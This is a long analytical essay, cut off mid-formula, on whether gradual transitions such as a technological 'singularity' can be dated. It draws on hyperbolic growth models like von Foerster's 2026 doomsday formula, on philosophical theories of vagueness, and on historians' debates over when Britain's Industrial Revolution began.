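1/x(t) = 1/x₀ − at, so x(t) = x₀/(1 − ax₀t).

The reciprocal 1/x falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = 1/(ax₀), where x becomes infinite. Since ax₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. A quantity that starts out growing at 1% a year becomes infinite after 100 years. It doubles in the first 50 years, again in the next 25 and again in the next 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 100 years.

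The date is sensitive to the measured rate. If the rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the quantity blows up after 91 years instead of 100. The same relative error matters less later on. When 50 years remain and the rate is 2%, mistaking it for 2.2% moves the date by less than five years.

Growth doesn't have to be exactly hyperbolic to reach infinity at a finite date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, show that the growth rate only has to rise with some positive power of the quantity, however small. If the growth rate of a quantity x is proportional to x^δ and starts at g, the time left is 1/(δg). Starting from 1% a year, that is 100 years for δ = 1, 200 years for δ = 0.5 and 1,000 years for δ = 0.1. At δ = 0, growth is exponential and there is no such date. In economic models, the outcome depends on whether returns to inputs are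 increasing or diminishing, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes as a "knife edge". If the exponent that measures those returns is slightly below one, growth eventually settles down, and if it is above one, output reaches infinity in finite time.

### Doomsday on a Friday

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most famous date from such a curve in *Science* on 4 November 1960, in an article called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food and space. They argued that humans might be different, since people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then overcome natural hazards better and so grow faster.

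To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population and let the data determine the power. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. An exponent of exactly 1 would make this the hyperbola derived above. The formula typically missed their data by about 7%. The 13th of November comes from the decimals in 2026.87, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the choice of day was a joke. As Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, remarks, the authors were evidently writing tongue in cheek.

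The table compares the formula with later population estimates. Those up to 1950 come from DeLong (1998), those for 1974 to 1999 from Johansen and Sornette, and the last from Science News' *The world population has now reached 8 billion*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1750 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
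| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 |

For just over three decades after the article appeared, the doomsday formula underestimated world population. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall below the curve around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says that population was still above the curve in 1994. This small disagreement could easily come from the population estimates used.

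The growth rate had fallen behind the formula much earlier. The formula requires a rate of 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% by about 1980 and 3% by 1994, but the actual rate peaked at 2.1% and then fell. Estimates of the peak's date differ. UN figures in The News International's *Growing world population to be 8 billion by 15th* put it between 1962 and 1965, while Roodman gives 1968 and Johansen and Sornette give 1970. All of these dates are before 1980, so the actual rate must have dropped below the formula's by about then. The population itself stayed above the curve for longer because it had previously grown faster than the formula required.

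Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. The average number per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Population still grows because large generations are reaching childbearing age and people live longer. Doubling times also stopped getting shorter. Global Issues' *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives 47 years for the doubling from two to four billion, which ended in 1974. The next doubling took 48 years, but on a hyperbola it would have taken about half as long as the previous one.

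Von Foerster and his colleagues had not ruled this out. They proposed that humanity control its own numbers with a "peoplo-stat", which would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. According to IBTimes UK, today's birth rate is slightly less than half the 1960 level. The world has come close to their target without any global control mechanism.

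The formula's doomsday date passed last month, when the world had about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July and a growth rate of 0.83% for the year, or roughly 190,000 more people per day. The US Census Bureau's figure for July, as reported in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026), is 8.2 billion. The formula fails even with its 5.5-year margin, because a doomsday in 2032 would require the population to be growing by 18% a year now. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

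### Later dates

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory to explain hyperbolic population growth. He assumed that more people produce more inventions, which everyone can use at once, and that technology limits how many people the world can feed. Together these assumptions imply that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer tested this by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. If the trend had continued without a break, population would have reached infinity early in this century. But Kremer was explaining the past, and he found the proportionality only up to about 1950.

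Johansen and Sornette studied population, world output and stock market indices, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. The range comes from adding oscillations to the basic curve and refitting it to eight versions of the population data covering slightly different years. The version that stopped at 1970 gave a significantly different result from the others, and they left it out of the range. The same population data gave 2078 without the oscillations and two solutions, 2056 and 2079, with them. The range of ten years therefore understates how much the answer depends on the choice of curve.

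David Roodman's model accounts for chance more fully, by letting random shocks such as plagues and wars affect all later growth. He based it on estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, the median year is 1527, but output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in some and still hasn't by 5000 CE in others. Even with the shocks, the chance that output never reaches infinity in a simulation starting from 2019 is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

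Both that number and the 16-year range depend on the equation having the right form. Roodman tested the form by fitting the model to the data before each point and checking where the next value fell among the simulated paths. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Nineteenth-century growth was thus faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower, which is a reason to distrust the date.

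In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the hyperbola that best fits two million years of output reaches infinity in 2004.

| Source | What grows | Date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 2026 | ±5.5 years |
| Kremer | Population | Early 21st century, if the trend had continued | None given |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output and share prices | 2052 | ±10 years, though other population fits give up to 2079 |
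| Roodman | World output | 2047 | ±16 years |
| Hanson, best hyperbola | World output | 2004 | None given |
| Kurzweil | Computing power, up to a threshold | 2045 | 3 to 7 years per tenfold error in the threshold |

Three of the dates fall within eight years of one another, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Kurzweil's date is not a point at which a curve becomes infinite, and the other two dates come from overlapping historical data, because most of the early estimates of output are really estimates of population.

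### A change of rate instead of infinity

The economist Robin Hanson offers an alternative in which nothing becomes infinite. He treats economic history as a series of exponential "modes", each growing at a constant rate until a faster one overtakes it.

A sum of two exponentials can contain a date. Suppose an old sector of the economy has a size of 100 and grows at 1% a year, while a new sector has a size of 1 and grows at 5%. The new sector catches up after ln(100)/0.04, or about 115 years, when the whole economy is growing at 3%, halfway between the two rates. The total is smooth throughout, but this time stands out, and rescaling the axes does not move it. The change is still gradual, since the new sector's share takes 110 years to go from 10% to 90%.

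Hanson fitted a sum of four exponentials to his data on world output, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. Output doubled every 230,000 years in the hunting mode and every 860 years once farming became dominant around 4700 BC. The doubling time fell to 58 years in a mode that took over in 1730, and to 15 years in an industrial mode that took over in 1903. The 58-year mode has no obvious interpretation, and Hanson suspected it was only there to make the transition to industry more gradual.

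Hanson therefore tried a second model, in which a separate parameter controls how sharp each transition is. It needed only three modes and fitted slightly better, but in it the industrial mode does not become dominant until 2020. The first model gave 1903 from almost the same data, so the date depends on how the modes combine. When Hanson refitted the second model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time of the industrial mode hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but its date moved to about 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

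In Hanson's second model, if the next growth mode is as much faster than industry as earlier modes were than their predecessors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date it arrives depends on which earlier mode sets the pattern. If output grows by as much under industry as it did under farming or hunting, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the growth of animal brains is the guide, it will arrive in 2072. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper says only that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

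### The early data

Choosing between one accelerating curve and a series of growth modes requires good data on the distant past, and the data are poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found very little support in archaeological data sets for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains that at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

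Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that he accepted much of the criticism of the data. For example, if estimates of the population in AD 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration over the following 1,500 years might not be real. But discarding bad data also removes some of the evidence against a hyperbola. Christiano thought that continuous acceleration fitted growth since 1500 well, while a series of three exponentials fitted it very badly despite having more parameters.

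Both points seem right to me as far as the evidence goes, but they bear on the date in different ways.

The modern record is good evidence that growth accelerated for several centuries. But calculating a blow-up date also requires the exponent δ, and Garfinkel distrusts the early data that would help determine it.

### What an infinite value means

An equation that reaches infinity at a certain date must fail by then, and the doomsday formula failed decades before its date. The equation gives no information about what happens when it fails. Johansen and Sornette take an infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, like a phase transition. They argue that friction and finite size smooth out any real singularity, so they count the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as evidence that the change has begun. They may be right, but if a slowdown supports the theory as much as an acceleration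 does, population data can hardly refute it.

Roodman shows that a small change in assumptions removes the infinity. In one example, an economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. It reinvests part of its output in all four, and because better technology multiplies the effect of the other three, yearly output rises to 4 after one generation, 36 after two and 1,764 after three. Growth keeps accelerating, but output is still finite after any finite number of generations. It becomes infinite at a definite date only if innovations are assumed to arrive and spread continuously, without delay.

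When Roodman added depletable natural resources to his model, output shot upwards and then collapsed. World population growth has instead slowed, while the total has continued to rise. Growth that ends in an explosion, a collapse or a slowdown can look hyperbolic for a long time, and fitting a curve to that period cannot show which will follow.

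## Whether a transition with no first moment can have a date

Perfect data on a growth curve would not settle when a transition happened, because words such as "transition" and "singularity" have no exact threshold. Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Smith points out that "heavy" is vague but "weighs over 20 kilograms" is not. An ancient argument about vague words seems to show that gradual transitions never happen.

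### The sorites argument

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, adding one more grain won't make one either. So a million grains do not make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the usual candidate for its inventor is Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. With days in place of grains, it goes like this:

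1. By some early day, the transition had not happened.
2. If the transition had not happened by one day, it had not happened by the next.
3. So the transition has not happened by any later day.

Premise (1) is true if the starting day is early enough. Premise (2) relies on what the philosopher Crispin Wright called the tolerance of vague words, meaning that a tiny difference never changes whether they apply. One day of progress looks like such a difference. Applying (2) 14,610 times, once for each day in a period of forty years, leads to (3).

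The conclusion is false, because the same reasoning would show that nobody ever grows up. A newborn is a child, and no child becomes an adult overnight, so pensioners are children. The argument also works backwards. A pensioner is an adult, and nobody who is an adult today was a child yesterday, so newborns are adults. The argument for (3) therefore gives no support to someone who doubts that a singularity will ever come, since it would also rule out every gradual change in history.

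Most philosophers think the error lies in premise (2), which is tempting because similar assumptions are nearly always safe in daily life. A person's address yesterday, for example, is almost certainly their address today. But if (2) is false, there seems to be a day by which the transition had not happened, followed by a day by which it had. Vague words are supposed to lack such sharp boundaries. Three theories of vagueness give different accounts of this apparent boundary.

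### An exact day that nobody can know

The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson accepts that the boundary exists. In his view, epistemicism, a vague statement about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. *Précis of "Vagueness"* (Williamson, 1997) sums up the case for this view. When someone takes a heap apart grain by grain, there is a last stage at which it is still a heap, but people have "no way of recognising that stage when it arrives" (Williamson, 2016).

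If Williamson is right, every transition has an exact first day, and a claim like Stripe's, that the singularity began on 1 January, is either true or false. But even if it were true, it would be a lucky guess. Williamson thinks that the way people use a word determines where its boundary lies. If they had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have fallen on another day, and someone who had named the right day would probably have named the same day and been wrong. A belief that could so easily have been false does not count as knowledge. Far from the boundary, a slight change in usage would not make the belief false, so people can know that a transition has not begun or that it is long over.

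Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, wrote that the view that vague words have sharp but undiscoverable boundaries would "hardly seem better than a superstition" if its defenders had not tried to explain it. They have to say what could fix such a boundary and why nobody can find it. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of a word's use, and that nobody knows either this pattern or the rule that links it to the boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody could recognize the right rule, because the only test would be whether it gave the right boundaries. Williamson replies that people made language but need not understand everything about it. He also thinks that keeping standard logic, which has worked well elsewhere, is worth accepting some mystery.

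This reply is less convincing for "singularity" than for "heap". Far fewer people have used "singularity" in this sense, and they have meant at least three things by it, so their usage seems unlikely to single out one day. The boundary could also move without any change in the technology. If enough people used the word as Musk and Altman do, it might come to fit 2026.

The philosopher J. R. G. Williams raises another difficulty in his survey *Vagueness*. People don't know which lottery ticket will win, but they readily accept that one will. If a transition's first day were merely unknown, they should accept just as readily that there is one. Delia Graff Fara, who also believed in sharp boundaries, explained the difference by arguing that the boundary of a vague word depends on the speaker's interests and moves as those interests change. On her account, whenever someone examines a pair of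 neighbouring days, the boundary lies somewhere else, so they never find it.

### A first day that is no particular day

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine, by contrast, treated vagueness as a gap in meaning. He imagined a word, "nice", that applies to every number above 15 and to no number below 13, with no rule for 13, 14 or 15. There is no fact to discover about whether 14 is nice, but people could complete the definition in several ways. Each admissible way of making a vague word exact is called a precisification. Fine proposed that a vague statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither, a view called supervaluationism.

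Every way of making "nice" precise gives a lowest nice number, which is 13 on some and 14, 15 or 16 on others. So it is true that there is a lowest nice number, but not true of any particular number that it is the lowest. Similarly, every exact threshold for a transition gives it a first day, and different thresholds give different days. So it is true that there was a first day, but not true of any particular day, such as 1 January, that it was the first. Premise (2) of the sorites argument is therefore false, although no particular pair of days makes it false.

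Precisifications also have to preserve the connections between statements. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. People may count it as pink or as red, but never as both. Likewise, if a transition is irreversible, no precisification can make it true that the transition had happened by March but not by April.

The obvious objection is that if some day was the first, there must be a particular day that was. Supervaluationists reply that this confuses two claims. They accept that some day comes first wherever one draws the line, but deny that the same day comes first every time, which is what a sharp boundary would require. Fine makes this easier to accept by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a place that keeps money, but "John went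 to the bank" is true only in the first sense, and "he did not" only in the second.

Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist, admits the result is counterintuitive but thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. Fine later changed his mind. By 2020 he was questioning whether borderline cases are logically possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*.

### A transition that becomes more nearly true

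Degree theorists think truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains Smith's version, in which a word is vague if statements applying it to two very similar things are always very similar in how true they are. Since the world changes little overnight, "the transition has happened" is almost exactly as true today as it was yesterday. The statement becomes truer over the years, with no first day on which the transition has happened.

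Degrees of truth give a neat account of the sorites argument. Suppose "the transition has not happened" goes from completely true to completely false over sixteen years, losing 1/5,844 of its truth each day. In the best-known logic with degrees of truth, each daily step of premise (2) is then 1/5,844 short of completely true. Nobody would notice an error that small in one step, but 5,844 of them add up to a completely false conclusion.

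Williamson objects to the way many degree theorists combine statements. If someone removes matching grains from two identical heaps, at some stage "there is a heap on the right" is half-true, and so is "there is a heap on the left". By the usual rules, "there is a heap on the right and no heap on the left" is then also half-true. But it should be completely false, because the two piles are still identical. It would likewise be completely false to say that one of two countries with identical histories had industrialized and the other had not.

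Degree theorists can answer by changing the rules for compound statements. They can define a statement's degree of truth as the share of precisifications (ways of making its vague terms precise) on which it is true. "Right but not left" then has a degree of zero, because every precisification treats duplicates alike. Dorothy Edgington developed a degree theory without the rules that cause this problem.

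It also seems absurd that "the transition has happened" could be true to a degree of exactly 0.5456 on a particular day. The first day on which it was even slightly true would be a sharp boundary. Smith replies that a vague language has many acceptable assignments of degrees, none of which is uniquely correct.

### Dates as intervals

Suppose a quantity rises smoothly from 0 at the start of 2005 to 100 at the start of 2045, and the transition has happened once the quantity passes a threshold. Nobody can say exactly where the threshold is, but any value from 30 to 70 is admissible.

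If the quantity rises in a straight line, it gains 2.5 a year, reaching 30 after 12 years and 70 after 28. Years before 2017 are clearly before the transition, years from 2033 onwards are clearly after it, and the sixteen years in between are borderline.

A steeper rise makes the borderline period shorter. The formula

x(t) = 100tⁿ / (tⁿ + (40 − t)ⁿ)

always goes from 0 to 100 over forty years. With n = 1 it is the straight line, and larger values of n make the middle steeper. To find when x reaches 30, set (t/(40 − t))ⁿ = 3/7 and solve for t. The curve is symmetrical, so x reaches 70 the same length of time before the end.

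| Rise per year at the midpoint | Clearly before | Borderline | Clearly after | Length of borderline period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (n = 1) | Before 2017 | 2017 to 2032 | From 2033 | 16 years |
| 5 (n = 2) | Before late October 2020 | Late October 2020 to early March 2029 | After early March 2029 | 8.3 years |
| 10 (n = 4) | Before late November 2022 | Late November 2022 to February 2027 | After February 2027 | 4.2 years |

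Doubling the speed roughly halves the borderline period. When n = 2, the quantity passes every admissible threshold during the 2020s, so "the transition happened in the 2020s" is true whichever of them one chooses, although no single day or year is right for all of them. On the straight line, the truth of that statement depends on the threshold, because the quantity passes thresholds below 37.5 before the decade begins and those above 62.5 after it ends.

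All three theories allow this kind of date. They differ only on claims that name a day within the borderline period. None of their proponents would recommend making such a claim, but an epistemicist would say that it might be true, a supervaluationist that it is neither true nor false, and a degree theorist who counts precisifications that it is almost completely false.

A date can be an interval. If a decade can separate the time before a transition from the time after it, then a continuous transition can have a date, and the puzzle about dating a singularity rests on the false assumption that it cannot.

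The ends of the interval are vague too. If 30 is an admissible threshold, it is hard to see why 29 is not. Suppose the lowest admissible threshold could be anything from 25 to 35, and the highest anything from 65 to 75. On the straight line, the borderline period might then begin at any time from 2015 to 2019 and end at any time from 2031 to 2035. In practice, a report can give a wider interval, such as 2015 to 2035, which is less precise but safer.

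Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a similar point about recursive self-improvement in November. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that it has no fixed starting time "at 8:52am on a Tuesday", but that it is still useful to think of a point where it "has clearly begun". By then people would be less and less involved, and accelerating progress would probably keep accelerating. Because this point marks the end of a borderline period, it gives the latest date by which self-improvement had started. Mowshowitz did not claim that this point had arrived, and mentioned full self-improvement as a possibility for 2027.

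He thinks that the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how a transition turns out, will probably be gradual too. He contrasts this with death: "Dead, on the other hand, is dead." Williamson, however, uses brain death as an example of vagueness, since it is unclear when in the process the person ceases to exist. Death seems sharper than the other cases mainly because it is usually quick. A death certificate can give the day if the borderline period lasts minutes.

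### Finding a boundary and stipulating one

Sometimes a change is so large and sudden that the choice of threshold doesn't affect the date. If the invented quantity jumped from 25 to 75 overnight, every admissible threshold would give the same date, and anyone with the data could find it. A jump from 40 to 60 would not be enough, because people who put the threshold at 35 or 65 would still give different dates.

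Where there is no boundary to find, people can stipulate one. The law does this with the age of majority. Courts and banks need to know who can sign a contract, and judging each person's maturity separately would be impractical, so the law sets a fixed age. The exact age can't be derived from facts about maturity. England lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970, although 18-year-olds had not suddenly become more mature. Anthropic has stipulated a threshold for AI's acceleration of research, and geologists have voted on whether to set a boundary for the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of human influence on the Earth.

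A stipulated threshold can still be a bad one. Fine says that people can close a gap in a word's meaning by a decision that extends the meaning without changing it. By that test, a threshold of 50 for the invented quantity is acceptable, but a threshold of 5 would change the word's meaning, just as setting the age of majority at four would change the meaning of "adult".

Within the admissible range, the best place for the line depends on its purpose. A regulator who fears acting too late might choose 30, while a historian who wants a date by which nobody could deny the transition might choose 70. Other people must also be able to check whether the quantity has crossed the line. If the line will settle a bet or trigger a rule, the parties should agree on it beforehand, because otherwise the losing side will want to move it.

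Stripe's founders wrote that they had "decided" on 1 January, which sounds like a stipulation. A stipulated date does no harm as a convenient way of counting days. But they supported theirs with business figures, as if they had discovered it.

Even careful stipulation leaves some vagueness. Endicott (1997) argues in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that nobody can eliminate it from the law. A council that fines people for dumping heaps of sand could replace "heap" with "more than one cubic metre", but it would still have to decide what counts as dumping.

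### Vagueness and ignorance

Uncertainty about a date can also come from poor data. Suppose everyone agrees on a threshold of 50, but measurements of the invented quantity may be wrong by 10 either way. On the straight line, an error of 10 shifts the date by four years, so the transition happened between 2021 and 2029. Better measurements would narrow this range to a single day. If people accept any threshold from 30 to 70, the same errors spread the possible dates from 2013 to 2037. Perfect measurements would then reduce the range only from 24 years to 16.

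Williams's survey uses two men to distinguish missing information from vagueness. He can't say whether Jimmy is bald because he has never seen him, and a photograph would probably settle it. Harry is a borderline case, and knowing the position of every hair on his head would not help. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already made this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the uncertainty in a vague statement comes from unsettled habits of speech, not from anyone's ignorance. Epistemicists do consider it ignorance, but they think people don't know where the word's boundary lies, and learning more about Harry's hair would not help them find it.

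The disputes of 2026 mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Whether AI can do the ten tasks in Gary Marcus's bet is mostly a question of fact, and the answer can change as AI improves. Roman Yampolskiy's reply to Altman suggests that the singularity requires AI to improve itself, but that depends on what "singularity" means. People who disagree about the meaning could have all the same data and still give different dates.

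*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, argues that uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty due to vagueness should not be merged, because they can justify different decisions even when they produce the same overall degree of belief. Suppose a company has promised to pause its research once a transition has happened, and its managers are half-confident that it has. If they agree on the threshold but doubt their measurements, they should pay for better ones. If they know the value is exactly 50 but can't agree whether 50 is enough, more measurements would waste money, and they need to decide what their promise meant.

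## Dating the Industrial Revolution

Historians still disagree about when Britain's Industrial Revolution happened, even though it is the most closely studied technological transition. They disagree partly because the records are poor and partly because they are dating different things, such as patents, cotton, investment or national income.

### From a king's accession to a take-off

In *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, Coleman (1989) traces the phrase "industrial revolution" to France, where writers of the 1820s and 1830s compared the new machines with the political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. Friedrich Engels made it a central idea of his 1845 book on the English working class. The phrase became common in English only after the economic historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884.

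Toynbee thought the old industrial system had lasted until 1760, the year George III became king. The usual end date, 1830, is the year George IV died. Toynbee saw the essence of the change as "the substitution of competition for the medieval regulations" that had governed production. Such rules lose their force at different times in different trades, so 1760 can only be a convenient marker.

The American economist W. W. Rostow introduced the term "take-off" to economics in the 1950s. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) dates the British take-off "from, say, 1783" and allows about two decades for it, because an economy has to show that it can absorb shocks and resume growing. *Historical growth modelling* gives his span as 1783 to 1802. In Rostow's view, one sign of a take-off is that a society can keep net investment at 10% of national income or more.

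Rostow conceded that this definition of a take-off is "essentially tautological". But whether Britain met it in those two decades is a question of fact, and later estimates suggest that savings and investment rose only gradually. A slowly rising ratio will pass 10% in some year, but nothing in the figures marks that year as the start of modern growth.

Rostow's other criterion, rapid growth in a few leading sectors, has held up better. In Britain the leading sector was cotton. Mokyr reports in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* that British raw cotton consumption grew by 10.8% a year between 1780 and 1800, and by 5.4% a year over the next four decades. The years from 1783 to 1802 are therefore a reasonable date for the take-off of the cotton industry, which was then a small part of the economy.

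### The slower growth estimates

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British growth that seemed to support a sharp acceleration. Twenty years later, Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised them downwards. The table, from Mokyr's compilation, shows growth in per cent a year.

| Period | Income per head, Deane and Cole | Income per head, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
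|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | – |

Deane and Cole estimated that the growth rate of income per head tripled around 1800. Crafts estimated that income per head grew more slowly during Rostow's take-off than it had before 1760, and that the big increase in its growth came only after 1830. In Crafts's estimates, the clearest change in industry was a tripling of the growth rate of output around 1760, seventy years before the clearest change in income.

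The revision depended heavily on the weight given to cotton. Cotton output rose by about 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. Harley argued that an earlier statistician, Walther Hoffmann, had in effect given cotton 12% of industrial output when its proper share was 6%. If everything else had doubled over those years, total output would have grown 3.3-fold with a weight of 6% and 4.5-fold with a weight of 12%.

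Javier Cuenca later argued that Crafts and Harley had underestimated industrial growth. He thought cotton prices had fallen faster than they assumed, so the same sales revenue meant more cloth. He estimated that industry grew 2.61% a year from 1770 to 1801, about double their latest figure. Crafts and Harley disputed his prices and objected that his series makes the cotton industry implausibly large in 1770.

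This disagreement matters a great deal for estimates of living standards. Cuenca's figures raise the estimated growth of the whole economy from 1% to about 1.4% a year, so total output rises by 75% between 1760 and 1801 instead of 49%. Population grew by about 40% over the same period, so income per head rose by about 25% on his figures and by only 6% on theirs.

Even Cuenca's figures do not produce a sudden change in the national total, and no plausible figures would, because a fast-growing sector has to become large before it can much affect the total, as with Hanson's growth modes. Mokyr imagines an economy in which a modern sector with a tenth of output grows at 4% a year and the rest grows at 1%. National growth is initially only 1.3%. The modern sector's share reaches 21% after thirty years and half after about seventy-four. If such a sector had suddenly begun growing at 4% in 1760,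 with an obvious kink in its own figures, it would have overtaken the traditional economy only around 1834.

### What national averages hide

In 1992 the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson criticized the new gradualism in "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution". They argued that national averages hid abrupt changes in particular industries and regions. They also doubted the averages themselves, because Crafts and Harley had left out industries such as glass, pottery and chemicals, and had assumed that services grew no faster than industry.

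Crafts's own figures for single industries support the first complaint. Cotton output grew by 1.37% a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 7.57% a year between 1760 and 1800. Annual growth in iron output rose from 0.60% to 4.10%, but in linen it rose only from 1.25% to 1.44%, and in leather from 0.25% to 0.57%. Growth accelerated far more in cotton and iron than in linen and leather, but the figures don't show whether this happened within a year or over a generation, because each rate is an average over four decades or more.

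Regions differed as much as industries did. In Hardy's (2016) view, the area around Manchester had a sudden revolution but Birmingham, where industry was older, did not. In neighbouring south Staffordshire, the historian Marie Rowlands found that coal-fired blast furnaces transformed the economy and the landscape within a generation of their arrival in 1766. A date based on one district might therefore not apply twenty miles away.

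Berg and Hudson also rejected the division of the economy into a modern sector and a traditional one. Paper-making mechanized but grew slowly, while coal mining grew quickly with old methods. Peter Temin used evidence from trade to argue that if technical progress had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain should have imported most other manufactures, but it exported buttons, soap, candles, glass and much else. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which Britain would export such goods even if progress outside cotton and iron was slow, because its growing population could not feed itself and the country had to pay for imported food.

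In a 1982 essay, the American economic historian Rondo Cameron called "industrial revolution" a misnomer that gives a "grossly misleading" idea of economic change. One of his reasons, according to Katigbak, was that machinery improved slowly and continuously over two centuries. Mokyr answers that a revolution requires change to be faster than before, but doesn't require society to have been static, and that the changes of 1760 to 1830 were far greater than those of the previous seventy years. He thinks the only real question about the name is whether it helps people understand one another.

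Cameron is right that the word "revolution" suggests a faster change than the one that occurred. But his objection does not change any of the dates, because historians can still ask when cotton output or income per head began to grow faster, whatever they call the period.

### How to find a trend break

A trend break is a date at which one fitted trend stops describing a series and another starts. To look for one, statisticians usually take logarithms and fit

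log y(t) = a + bt + c · max(0, t − k).

Here b is the old growth rate, c is the change in that rate, and k is the date of the break, where the two lines meet. They first fit a single line, with c = 0, and add up its squared errors. Then they try every possible date for the break and keep the one with the smallest total. If two lines fit much better than one, they accept the break. The other dates that fit almost as well form an interval around the best one.

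The threshold for "much better" has to be high, because two lines always fit at least as well as one, and searching over many dates makes it more likely that random errors will look like a break. Even a successful test doesn't show that the change was sudden. If growth had accelerated smoothly for a century, two lines would still fit better than one, and the procedure would place a break somewhere in the middle.

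A change in growth also takes time to detect. Suppose growth rises from 2% to 5% a decade, and measurements are typically wrong by 5%. After one decade, the quantity is about 3% above its old trend (1.05/1.02), which is less than the typical error. The gap grows to 6% after two decades, 9% after three and 12% after four. If a reading must differ from the old trend by twice the typical error, or 10%, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, no single reading will reveal the break until the fourth decade. Combining all the readings could reveal it in the third, but only to someone who already knew the old trend exactly and when to start looking.

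Dating the break is harder than detecting it. Even with twenty readings on each side of the break, or four centuries of data in total, the 95% interval for k would extend about twenty years either way. With only four readings after the break, it would be roughly twice as wide. These figures assume independent errors. If one bad estimate tends to follow another, both detection and dating take longer.

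Larger breaks in growth can be detected sooner. Richard Sullivan found that growth in English patents rose from 0.54% to 3.63% a year in the late 1750s. A series that changed this much would be 35% above its old trend after only ten years. His finding is the best statistical support for the traditional starting date, but it dates a change in patenting, and patent counts are only a rough measure of invention.

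### A break around 1600

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) tries to date the start of growth in England by looking for a break in productivity, the output that people get from a given amount of land, labour and capital. It covers the years 1250 to 1870. Output that far back is hard to measure, so the paper infers productivity from wages and population, which have better records.

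Wages alone would be misleading. When plague killed much of the population, the survivors had more land each, so an extra worker added more to the harvest and employers paid more. Real wages rose a great deal between 1300 and 1450, as the population halved, and fell again as it recovered. In its simplest form, the correction is

w = φ + a − αl,

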